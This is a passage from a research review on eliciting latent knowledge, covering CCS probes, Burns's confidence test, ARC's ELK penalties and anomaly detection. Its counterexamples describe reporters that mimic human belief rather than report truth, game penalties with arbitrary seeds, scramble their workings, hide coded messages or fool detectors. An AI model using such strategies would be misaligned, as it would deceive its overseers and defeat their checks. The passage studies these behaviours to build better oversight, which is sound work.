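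The theorem doesn't cover methods that don't train on verdicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, a predictor that learns from a fixed set of statements. A preparation step rewrites most text in the form "someone claimed X". It keeps plain "X" for measurements, calculations and proofs, and for hypotheses whose probability the predictor has to estimate. The predictor could then treat the popularity of a claim about polygraphs as a fact about people, and estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the preparation step must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. The predictor may also face a version of the original problem of separating truth from human belief, because for many claims the data would contain only reports. It would have to extend the meaning of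 plain "X" from measured cases to unmeasured ones.

The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers think in terms of the same variables. This strengthens the negative result in one way, since the evaluation simulator remains possible even when the agent's knowledge needs no translation. But it leaves out Christiano's main reason for expecting the simulator, which is that translating an unfamiliar model of the world may be more complicated than predicting a person. The theorems don't show that the simulator is more likely than the honest agent when the feedback is perfect.

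### What carries over to label-free search

CCS has no evaluator, so Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply to it. Using labels to decide which group of statements is true changes little, because a probe can hardly learn anyone's errors from a single choice between two options.

The reasoning behind Theorem 5.2 carries over better because it needs only two candidates that the selection procedure can't distinguish. Farquhar and colleagues had already shown that the CCS loss allows such pairs. Again, the conclusion is only that a search may return human belief.

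The same limit applies to CCS, even though CCS reads a model's activations and the theorem concerns training that uses only behaviour. This is because the CCS loss depends only on the probe's outputs, wherever in the network they come from. Reading activations helps only if the search also uses some internal difference between the two features, such as how the model computes them or what it uses them for.

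## Using questions that people cannot answer

A model's own knowledge and its prediction of human belief should differ most on questions that are too hard for people. A capable model may know the answer to such a question while predicting that people don't. Collin Burns's December 2022 post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge ..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, proposed using this difference to identify the model's own belief without anyone knowing the answers.

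### The proposal

Burns put forward four hypotheses about a future language model that knows more than people do:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them with a method like CCS. After finding one, they search for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One of these features is the model's own belief.
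4. Researchers can work out which one it is without labels.

If the first three are right, the only remaining step is to choose from a short list of features. Burns measured this choice in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two options. He usually imagined one to three bits remaining, or two to eight features. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 features, probably wouldn't be very different, and that narrowing the options to such a list might solve nearly the whole problem.

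In the simplest case, the list has two features, human belief and the model's own belief. Burns suggested comparing them on questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The human-belief feature should be close to 0.5 on these, because people don't know the answers, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. Burns credited this idea to Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher.

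### The test in numbers

One way to make the comparison is to use the confidence term of the CCS loss, which is the square of the smaller of a probe's two probabilities.

Suppose that researchers collect 1,000 hard questions. People are unsure about 600 of them and confidently wrong about the other 400, and the model knows every answer. The average confidence loss of the human-belief feature is

$$\frac{600 \times 0.5^2 + 400 \times 0^2}{1000} = 0.15.$$

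The model's own belief has a loss of zero, so the test selects it. People are confident about 400 of the questions, but the test still selects the model's belief because people are unsure about the rest.

A model might also have a third feature, which represents what a confident pundit would say. Pundits write a lot of text, so predicting them would be somewhat useful to a model. The pundit in this example has a firm opinion on all 1,000 questions and gets about half of them right.

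| Feature | Loss on the 600 | Loss on the 400 | Average loss | Correct answers (unknown to the researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human belief | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | About 30%, by guessing on the 600 |
| Model's own belief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Confident pundit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The test still rules out human belief, but it can't distinguish between the other two. It would select the pundit if the model were slightly less than certain of its answers. It would also select the pundit if the third hypothesis were false and the model's own belief weren't on the list, and we couldn't tell from the result that this was a mistake.

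If a feature is at 0.5 on a fraction $u$ of the questions and at 0 or 1 on the rest, its average loss is $u/4$. The test therefore selects whichever feature is at 0.5 least often, which needn't be the model's own belief. For example, another 1,000 questions might be about diets and food supplements, where the evidence is thin but opinions are strong. If the model is unsure about 700 of them and people are unsure about only 200, the model's own belief has a loss of 0.175 and human belief has a loss of 0.05, so the test selects human belief. A model does worse on this test if it recognises how weak the evidence is.

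The confidence term also has a flaw when used alone, because it ignores whether the two probabilities are consistent. A probe that gives 0.05 to both "Yes" and "No" has a confidence loss of only 0.0025, but its averaged estimate is 0.5. Roger (2023) reported in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that CCS probes often treated both texts as true or both as false on new questions. Their total loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything.

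Using the averaged estimate would avoid counting such a probe as confident. But an average near 0.5 could then mean either that the feature indicates uncertainty or that the probe gives inconsistent probabilities to a statement and its negation, so a probe that tracks the model's own belief, but poorly, might fail the test. Training on the hard questions should reduce this problem. One of the creators of CCS noted in a reply to Roger that this is always possible, since the method needs no labels.

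### What a misaligned AI would say

A model might also represent the answers that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals) would give. The model would presumably represent this AI as very knowledgeable, so the AI's answers to hard questions would be confident and the confidence test wouldn't exclude them.

Burns sketched a different check for this case, to be used when researchers have found both features but don't know which is which. If one is the model's own belief, the simulated AI says something false exactly where the two disagree. Burns hypothesized that researchers could force the simulation to be "aware" of its lies, meaning that its activations would contain information about when it is lying. The activations behind the model's own belief would contain less of this information.

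The researchers could then train one probe on each set of activations to predict where the features disagree. If the first probe is right 95% of the time and the second 60%, the first set of activations probably belongs to the simulated liar.

Burns called this a very rough sketch. Both features come from one network, so it isn't obvious how to obtain a separate set of activations for each. A model that routinely predicts what other people will say might also represent where they are wrong, which would make the two probes more alike. In response to the worry that the simulated AI would try to defeat the check, Burns argued that it probably wouldn't know about the check, because the model would already be using this feature for ordinary prediction. Burns also thought that developers might be able to train or prompt the model to represent such an AI less readily.

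The check doesn't help with sincere mistakes. Someone who believes that polygraphs work isn't lying when they say so, and simulating that person doesn't require keeping track of the error.

### How many belief features there are

Burns expected a model to have few truth-like features, while Farquhar and colleagues expect many, such as the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. These positions are closer than they look, because Burns's claim is about what a model computes consistently, whatever the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues' is about what is useful for it to represent. A model might be able to predict thousands of people's opinions but compute only a few of them while reading any one question. The experiments with Alice don't settle this, because the prompts introduced her, and Burns made an exception for people the prompt mentions.

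Huben made a stronger objection in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (2022). Language models are good at role-play, so a superhuman one might represent hundreds of superhuman characters with different outlooks, such as an anarcho-syndicalist and a bland liberal. These characters would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority could be wrong, so a vote wouldn't identify the truth. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the others, but wanted experimental evidence of this.

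Superhuman characters are harder to rule out than ordinary people because they would be confident about hard questions. Their number matters less, because choosing one feature from 300 takes just over eight bits of information, which is within the ten that Burns was prepared for. But the confidence test removes exactly the features that are unsure about the hard questions, so if most of the 300 are confident, nearly all eight bits are still needed after the test. Labels on easy questions would remove only characters who get easy questions wrong.

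A few directions can also be combined into a huge number of candidates. Suppose a model represents truth along a different direction for each topic, such as geography, medicine and law. Adding these directions together gives one that works for every topic. Reversing the medical direction before adding gives another that is just as consistent about negation, but treats true medical claims as false and false ones as true. With $k$ topics there are $2^k$ such combinations, or more than a million for 20 topics.

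Most of these combinations would match nobody's beliefs and wouldn't be useful to the model, so Burns could reasonably say they aren't features. A search based only on the loss would still need some other way to exclude them.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured a separate truth axis for each category of fact in small language models, and found that the axes were arranged similarly from model to model. It also compared a single truth axis with a probe that could use all the activations. The single axis fell further behind the probe when there were more facts the model could not produce. If this also holds for larger models, a single direction would be least reliable on questions at the edge of what a model knows, which is where researchers would want to use the confidence test.

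### Attempts to list the features

Roger came closest to carrying out the search that Burns described. The method, Recursive CCS, follows an idea from Nora Belrose. It trains CCS probes one after another, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Roger ran 20 rounds on UnifiedQA and on GPT-J, an older model trained only to predict text.

Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. For probes trained on all the datasets together, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy on UnifiedQA from 92% to 91%. Combinations of the probes were often good probes too. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that choosing the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information.

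The CCS creator who replied to Roger doubted that these were different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated groups in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can divide them and classify them the same way. For example, suppose the activations consist of 20 numbers, each of which is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, plus a little noise. A probe that used any one of these numbers would be accurate, so 20 probes could have directions at right angles to one another and still measure the same property.

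Another of Roger's experiments seemed to support this reply, but it doesn't show whether there is one feature or several. Roger took the direction from the average false statement to the average true one and removed it from the activations. Both CCS and a probe trained with labels then fell to about 50% accuracy, as they would if there were only one feature. But a reader constructed artificial data with two independent dimensions that each predicted the label, and removing the corresponding direction made linear probes fail there too.

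The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. Roger used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, and people can answer the questions in them. A probe for the model's own belief and a probe for human belief would give nearly the same answers, so the experiment couldn't have revealed whether the 20 probes included both kinds. To find out, researchers would need to compare the probes' answers on questions that people get wrong.

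Burns's version of the search requires features to be uncorrelated, which is stricter than requiring their directions to be at right angles. This would exclude the 20 redundant numbers in the example above, but it could also exclude the feature researchers want. In the earlier example of ten questions, the human-belief probe and the own-credence probe disagreed on only two, which gives a correlation of 0.6. If the search found human belief first, it would then reject the model's own belief. Researchers could instead require each new feature to differ from the earlier ones on some minimum number of questions, but they would have to choose that number without knowing how often people are wrong.

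Schouten and Bloem offer a more systematic way to look for several features. They solve an eigenproblem instead of training individual probes. This standard calculation produces a set of directions at once, each with a number called its eigenvalue. They look for directions along which the two activations in a contrast pair cancel when added together, relative to how much the activations vary along that direction. This avoids mistaking a direction for a consistent feature just because the activations barely vary along it.

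The eigenvalues help show whether a dataset isolates a single feature. Schouten and Bloem found that the datasets on which CCS was unreliable failed to do this. They also extended the method to several features and reproduced an earlier result in which truth shares a small subspace with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). This shows that a label-free method can separate truth from another feature, but polarity is grammatical, and separating truth from somebody's beliefs may be much harder.

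Finding several directions doesn't always mean finding several features. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) looks for a set of directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and treats every combination

$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \quad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

as a representation of the same concept of truth, leaving out the case where all the weights are zero. Because the weights can't be negative, the reversed combinations from the topic example aren't included. But the single concept is an assumption of the method, and the labels are the model's own yes-or-no answers. The method therefore can't show whether a cone represents what the model believes or what it expects people to say.

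No published experiment appears to have applied the confidence test to such a list. Canavan and colleagues built their ensembles with a similar hope, but didn't weight the probes by their confidence on hard questions.

### Choosing the questions

The confidence test needs questions that people can't answer and the model can. Researchers can check the first condition by asking people, but a model predicting the answers of people who don't know doesn't always give 0.5. Most people would guess that a randomly chosen chemical doesn't cure malaria, and they would usually be right. A model that predicted their answers would therefore be confident, even though none of them knew anything specific about the chemical. Asking which of two unfamiliar chemicals dissolves faster gives people less reason to lean one way.

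The second condition is harder to check because researchers don't know what the model knows. If the questions are too hard, the model's own belief will also be near 0.5 and the test will give no useful result. Researchers could keep only questions on which at least one feature is far from 0.5, but this would also keep every question on which only the pundit is far from 0.5.

Confidence can also come from the method and have little to do with knowledge. The label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were nearly as confident about political value judgements as about maths. Moving a probe to harder questions may also cause problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions vary a lot between layers and emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. Even simple instructions to judge correctness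 changed the directions and how well the probes carried over to other tasks. A probe found on easy factual questions might therefore measure something else on hard reasoning questions, where its confidence would be weak evidence of what the model believes.

Researchers could first try the test on a task that has an answer key and on which a model is better than people. A possible candidate is the task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* on which a label-free method was more accurate than people. The researchers would choose a feature by its confidence, then use the key to check whether it was more accurate than the other features. They would also need to record how sure people were of their answers, since people's 60% accuracy on this task could mean that they were unsure or that they were confident but wrong.

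Researchers could also use questions whose answers will arrive later, such as the results of experiments already under way. They would have to commit to a feature before the results came in. This would be closer to the intended use, because nobody could know the answers in advance, but it would still test the method only on questions that people eventually answer.

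## Penalising a reporter for working like a human simulator

The confidence test uses only a feature's outputs, but developers could also examine the computation that produces them. In the SmartVault problem, the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, while the direct translator looks up what the predictor has already computed. These computations differ even when they give the same answer, so developers could try to penalise the human simulator's computation.

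Christiano and colleagues do this by adding a regulariser $R$ to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the answers} + \lambda R,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With error-free labels the two reporters tie on the answers, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

The ELK report tests five such penalties and finds a counterexample to each. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Prizes went to proposals that survived every counterexample published by then, and ARC then described new counterexamples to these proposals as well.

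ARC considers any possible counterexample enough to reject a method, but some counterexamples assume much more than others. This difference matters to anyone who would accept a method that usually works.

### Counterexamples that need only expensive translation

The simplest penalty is on complexity, measured for example by the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the world, while a direct translator needs only definitions, such as which of the predictor's variables represent a diamond. Developers could train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator needs very few definitions.

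This fails if the predictor is large enough. The person's model has a fixed size, but the definitions get longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor tracks solid objects. If it tracks molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs increasingly complicated functions to find the people, and eventually simulating a person is simpler. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the physics example realistic, but they think translation could already be quite complex for existing networks.

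A penalty on computation time is more promising. The human simulator has to do inference in the person's whole Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. A larger predictor makes the translator slower, because almost any question could involve many of the predictor's variables when there are $10^{13}$ of them. But a larger predictor has also done more inference for the translator to reuse.

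The counterexample assumes that the training questions don't require much inference. The human simulator then needs a roughly constant amount of computation, and translation becomes slower than simulation when the predictor is large enough. Some inference is certainly too hard to simulate, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, but the translator probably couldn't do it either. Developers would need questions that take a lot of computation to answer by simulation and little to answer by translation. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a dataset of such questions exists.

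The human simulator ignores anything the footage doesn't show, so several prize proposals rewarded reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the camera goes dark for a minute and then shows a diamond again. A person thinks it equally likely that the diamond is safe and that somebody has swapped it for a fake. In fact, somebody swapped it in 100 of 1,000 such scenes, and the predictor represents which ones. The table gives the variability of each reporter's answers in bits, using the formula $H_2(p)$ from the toy model of how a truth feature arises. Here $p$ is the fraction of scenes in which the reporter answers "safe".

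| Reporter | Answers "safe" | Answers "stolen" | Correct answers | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | Always answers "50% likely to be safe" | | | 0 bits |
| Direct translator | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.47 bits |
| Random-seed reporter | 500 | 500 | About 500 | 1 bit |

The random-seed reporter gets the highest reward without translating anything. It works in three steps:

1. It works out how likely a person would consider each possible world, as the human simulator does.
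2. It converts the predictor's state into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, for example by adding up all the activations and keeping only the digits after the sixth decimal place.
3. If the number is below 0.5, it picks the world where the diamond is safe. Otherwise it picks the world with the swap. It then answers every question as if that world were real.

The reporter's answers agree with one another and with the footage, so nobody checking a single scene would notice a problem. A tiny change in the predictor's state changes the arbitrary number completely, so the reporter also does well if training rewards sensitivity to such changes. Where the footage leaves people almost certain, nearly every number leads to the same world, and the reporter still matches nearly all the labels.

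The last two steps add very little complexity or time to simulating a person. If simulation is much simpler or faster than translation, the random-seed reporter is too, so a penalty on complexity or time won't exclude it.

Other proposals penalised reporters that helped predict people. A human simulator contains a model of human reasoning, so a second network that reads its activations should easily predict other things about people, such as how unsure they are. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are so scrambled that adapting it to another task is harder than learning to predict people from scratch. Many researchers find it plausible that any program can be scrambled this thoroughly, and ARC expects simpler scrambling to be enough here. Ordinary training gives a reporter no obvious reason to scramble its workings, but this penalty would. The counterexample again assumes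 only that simulation, including the scrambling, takes less computation than translation.

### Counterexamples that depend on how the predictor works

Some penalties fail only if the predictor also has a particular structure. One of these penalises dependence on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but a human simulator's answer also depends on the predicted footage. For example, if a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the simulator can't answer until the predictor has represented the rip.

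Christiano and colleagues therefore penalise the total computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

This fails if the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a skilled robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe, even if the predictor has not yet worked out whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. In this case it answers "safe" too early. Some prize entries limited how many activations a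 reporter could read. Most versions of this have a similar problem, because determining what people will believe may take fewer activations than determining the truth.

Another penalty is for working with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of one predictor. For instance, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense if another predictor used those variables differently. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage and actions in the same way. To detect this, Christiano and colleagues search for a simpler predictor that works with the same reporter. If the real predictor has weights $\theta$ and the reporter has weights $\phi$, the penalty is

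$$L(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L(\theta') + \|\phi\|^2, \qquad L(\theta) = \text{inconsistency}(\theta, \phi) + \|\theta\|^2.$$

The inconsistency term is large if the reporter's answers look wrong to a person who sees the predicted footage. The squared terms measure complexity, so the penalty is high if a much simpler predictor would work just as well with the same reporter.

A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of its predictor and checking whether it is connected to that predictor. If it is, the reporter simulates a person; otherwise, it outputs nonsense. Storing the description adds little complexity only if the description is short. Even an enormous predictor can have a short description, because a simulation of physics can track huge numbers of atoms using the same few laws. But Christiano and colleagues consider the penalty promising where the reporter is much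 less complex than the predictor, which they think is typical.

One prizewinning proposal was to penalise a reporter if its answers change abruptly between scenes with similar activations. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts up a screen showing a picture of the room, each time taking half as long as the time before. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a translator's answers barely change, but a human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe.

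But similar activations don't always represent similar events. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" changes the activations slightly but their meaning a lot. The direct translator's answers would then jump more often than the simulator's. ARC hasn't found a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

Abram Demski's prizewinning proposal uses the reporter to intervene on the predictor. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes one of the reporter's answers, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. They then rerun the later parts of the computation and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. If the reporter is a direct translator, removing the diamond should have sensible consequences for everything that depends on it.

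The counterexample is a reporter that treats one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a person answering under that assumption. Altering the signal is then the smallest change that works, and the resulting answers are always plausible. Developers could block this by making each answer depend on a fixed set of variables, but a predictor may not store a given kind of fact in a fixed place.

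Another proposal is to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors and penalise large changes from one reporter to the next. This resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model which starts out honest will stay honest because each update is small. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of modelling the world alongside the old one. An honest reporter would need a new set of definitions to translate the new model, even if the predictor hardly uses that model at first, so simulating a person may be the smaller update. The resulting reporter might be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulate people for the rest.

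### Counterexamples that need further pessimistic assumptions

The random-seed reporter's answers vary a lot but aren't very useful. So the most common idea among the prizewinners was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. If the second AI has limited computing power, it can't work backwards from the random-seed reporter's arbitrary choices.

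The basic version fails because a reporter can hide a code in its wording, or in its answers to questions on which people have no opinion. ARC thinks this is almost always possible, so it doesn't treat the possibility as a substantial new assumption. Better versions restrict the reporter to a few possible answers and check that its answers are consistent. To cheat, the reporter then has to encode its message by choosing which complete and plausible world to describe, which may take too much computation.

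A reporter can feasibly encode information this way if the world has details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers can avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage also does not show some relevant details, including whether anybody tampered. ARC considers it a substantive additional assumption that a reporter can easily encode information this way, and gave prizes to the proposals that could be defeated only under that assumption.

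Defeating the compression proposal also requires an extra assumption. Developers compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter, keeping enough information to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. A human simulator would then lack the footage it needs. In the counterexample, the compressor computes what a person would believe and stores only that, in the shortest possible code. This code can be shorter than anything a translator could use, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people.

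The obvious way to find such a code is to list every possible world, which would take far too long. ARC acknowledges that compression does seem to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed, and that it is also pessimistic to assume an approximation that needs little compute. It expects that in practice the best compressor would translate some things and imitate people on others.

The ELK report's fifth penalty, for inconsistency across inputs, is also difficult to defeat. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them, which it has a 1% chance of doing. In some scenes, the SmartVault's plan repeatedly accesses one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera, so it assigns tampering a 49% probability in these scenes. People notice the memory access but don't understand its significance, so they assign tampering a 1% probability.

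The camera shows a diamond in about half of these scenes. Each time, the human simulator infers that either the SmartVault stopped the robber or someone tampered with the camera, but probably not both, because either would explain the image. Across all scenes, it therefore gives a 25% chance of tampering, a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, and less than a 1% chance of both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. The direct translator treats them as independent, so a penalty on unexplained negative correlations would favour the direct translator.

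This check is stronger than the one in CCS, which a coherent person's beliefs can pass. The human simulator's beliefs about each scene may be coherent, but together they are inconsistent with how often the camera shows a diamond.

A bad reporter could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to cancel them. To know which way to adjust, it must identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor several times. It could avoid this if a much smaller model, perhaps twice the size of the person's own model, were enough to reveal their errors. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might make translation take much less computation than cheating.

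### If truth is linearly readable

Most of these counterexamples depend on translation being hard, which may not be true of the networks developers train. In a 2022 reply to Burns, Christiano granted that if a model represents truth linearly, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report. He thought the main question was how simply a model represents truth, and that this mattered more than whether the training used labels. He also thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would remain the simpler option for at least some time after models surpass people.

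A linear probe can't do inference in a person's Bayes net, pick a possible world or scramble its own workings, so using only linear probes excludes the elaborate reporters with no need for a penalty. It doesn't exclude a probe that reads a prediction of human belief the model has already computed. If the model represents both its own credence and that prediction linearly, the probes for each have the same number of weights and take the same time to run, so limiting size or run time doesn't help to choose between them.

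A penalty on the size of the weights can even favour a probe for human belief over one for the model's own credence. Suppose a probe needs a weighted sum of 3 or −3 to give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. If the activations vary by 5 units on either side of the centre along the human-belief direction, the weight vector needs a length of 0.6. If they vary by only 2.5 units along the truth direction, the length has to be 1.2. The squared lengths are 0.36 and 1.44, so the probe for the model's own credence gets four times the penalty, only because the model represents that credence less prominently.

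A linear truth-like feature could represent either the model's own knowledge or its prediction of what a human would believe. Burns suspected that linear probes worked in 2022 because the models had a linear representation of what a human would say, and Zhu and colleagues also used linear probes for a character's beliefs.

Some of the other ELK penalties could also apply to a choice between two linear features, though this is inferred from how they work, not shown by experiment. Penalising late variables would favour the feature that becomes readable in an earlier layer. That could be the feature for human belief, because a model might recall the popular view of polygraphs at once but need more layers to weigh the evidence. Rewarding usefulness to a second AI could also favour human belief, because what people believe is very useful for predicting what they write.

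Penalising a reporter for being useful in predicting what people will say looks more suitable, because the objection was that a human simulator could scramble its workings, which a linear probe can't do. But on most questions the model's own credence also predicts what people will say, because people are usually right. The penalty would have to focus on cases where people are wrong or unsure, which requires information about people's answers. It might also fail to rule out a probe that tracks expert opinion.

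### ARC's work since the prize

In November 2022, ARC described a different approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection. It involves checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, rather than asking a reporter whether the diamond is safe.

Developers first collect scenes in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. They then look for an explanation of how the predictor's computations produce this footage, for example that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new scene, they check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber designed the fake to match. The original explanation no longer applies, and nobody has had to translate the predictor's variables into human terms to check this.

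ARC also suggested test cases for language models, one of which is close to the problem of separating knowledge from human belief. A character in a story might answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because the model predicts that the character lacks that knowledge. A method given examples of only one of these mechanisms should be able to flag the other.

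The method depends on the normal reason being the right one. In the vault, developers can try to ensure this by leaving out scenes with tampering. But a language model might say that cats are mammals because it predicts that people would say so. If it then says that polygraphs work for the same reason, that reason is the normal one, and the method wouldn't flag the answer. Collecting only statements that people get right wouldn't fix this.

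Experiments have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many detectors on language models fine-tuned to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

Finding the explanations may be the hardest part. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified it as the main technical risk, because there was no simple argument that it should be feasible. By October 2024, ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the ELK report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". ARC had turned to "heuristic explanations", which are meant to account for a network's behaviour without proving anything about it.

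One possible use of heuristic explanations is to estimate how often a model does something too rare to appear in ordinary tests. In small language models, a method inspired by them gave better estimates than random sampling, but not better than methods that search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. ARC has also considered training a model to minimise the expected score from a catastrophe detector. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it, the familiar problem of an evaluator that makes mistakes.

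In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts that the explanations can be found at all. When GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", the only explanation inside the network is that "Obama" followed "Barack" in the training data. An explanation has to be allowed to stop there, but if it can also stop at "the model behaves nicely when asked to", it may miss deception.

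Looking for deeper explanations everywhere would take too long. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both, and a search could waste time working out Newton's theory. The author suggests that explanations will probably have to be limited to what the model itself understands, but worries that this limit may not make sense. If explanations are limited this way, the new approach also needs an account of what a model knows, which ELK researchers have never formally defined.

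Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* sets out a plan to explain a network's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and then define a better loss. The plan assumes that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. It also assumes that finding these explanations isn't much harder than finding the phenomena, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

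On its website, ARC still refers readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda, but describes its current work as trying to understand network outputs better than random sampling can. Christiano also expects explanations to help developers define losses in terms of the causes of a regularity. These losses would be the closest successor to the ELK penalties. ARC hasn't developed this idea much recently because Christiano expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

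## Anchoring the search with labels and better evaluators

Consistency checks and penalties are used to search for the model's own knowledge without any known answers. But people know the answers to many questions, and those answers are useful evidence. Several proposals add some of these answers to the search in ways meant to keep people's mistakes out.

### Easy questions with known answers

Easy-to-hard generalisation trains on questions that people can answer. It works on harder questions only if the easy labels are correct, the model knows the harder answers, and the training picks up truth rather than another property that matches it on the easy questions.

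Human belief also matches the labels, and careful labelling makes the match closer. Developers who want correct labels will keep the questions people answer reliably and drop the doubtful ones. But people are reliable where their beliefs are true, so the dropped questions include those where human belief and truth differ, which developers could have used to tell the two apart.

Developers could instead purposely add questions about common misconceptions to the training set and ask experts to label them. Suppose they train on 1,000 questions, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a probe gives to the correct answer. Suppose also that one probe reads the model's own credence, which is right every time, and another reads human belief. Each gives 0.95 to the answer it favours. If people are right about all 1,000 questions, both probes have an average loss of 0.051.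 If people are wrong about ten, the human-belief probe's average loss rises to 0.081, so minimising the loss favours the probe that reads the model's own credence.

This doesn't help with expert opinion, because experts' labels match what those experts think. A label could contradict earlier expert opinion on a question that experts got wrong until a recent experiment, but only if the model's training data ends before the experiment. Even popular belief is hard to exclude in practice. Canavan and colleagues found that adding easy labels to the CCS loss helped only sometimes.

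### Models taught to err

To see which property a method detects on hard questions, researchers need a model that can give two competing answers, and they need labels for both. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made such models by fine-tuning existing ones, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 41 = 74 and rejects 64. He also thinks that the largest city in any region is its capital.

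Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses about how such a model stores what each character knows:

- Context-dependent knowledge: the activations represent a character's answer only when that character is in the prompt. A probe then couldn't read the truth while the model is answering as Bob.
- Context-independent knowledge: the activations represent both characters' answers all the time, so a probe could read Alice's answer in Bob's prompts.
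- The "chameleon" hypothesis: only the truth, or the view of some typical character, is always present, and the model adjusts it to suit whoever is in the prompt. This helps only if the typical character is truthful.

In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and applied them to the hardest quarter in Bob's. They scored each probe by

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

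The floor, which averaged 0.53, is how well a probe trained to give Bob's answers separates true from false. The ceiling, which averaged 0.87, is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

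Probes trained on Bob's answers also tended to keep giving Bob's answers when Alice was in the prompt. The models therefore seem to have represented both answers at once, which fits the context-independent hypothesis best. This was clearest in the middle layers. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes switched to whatever the model was about to output.

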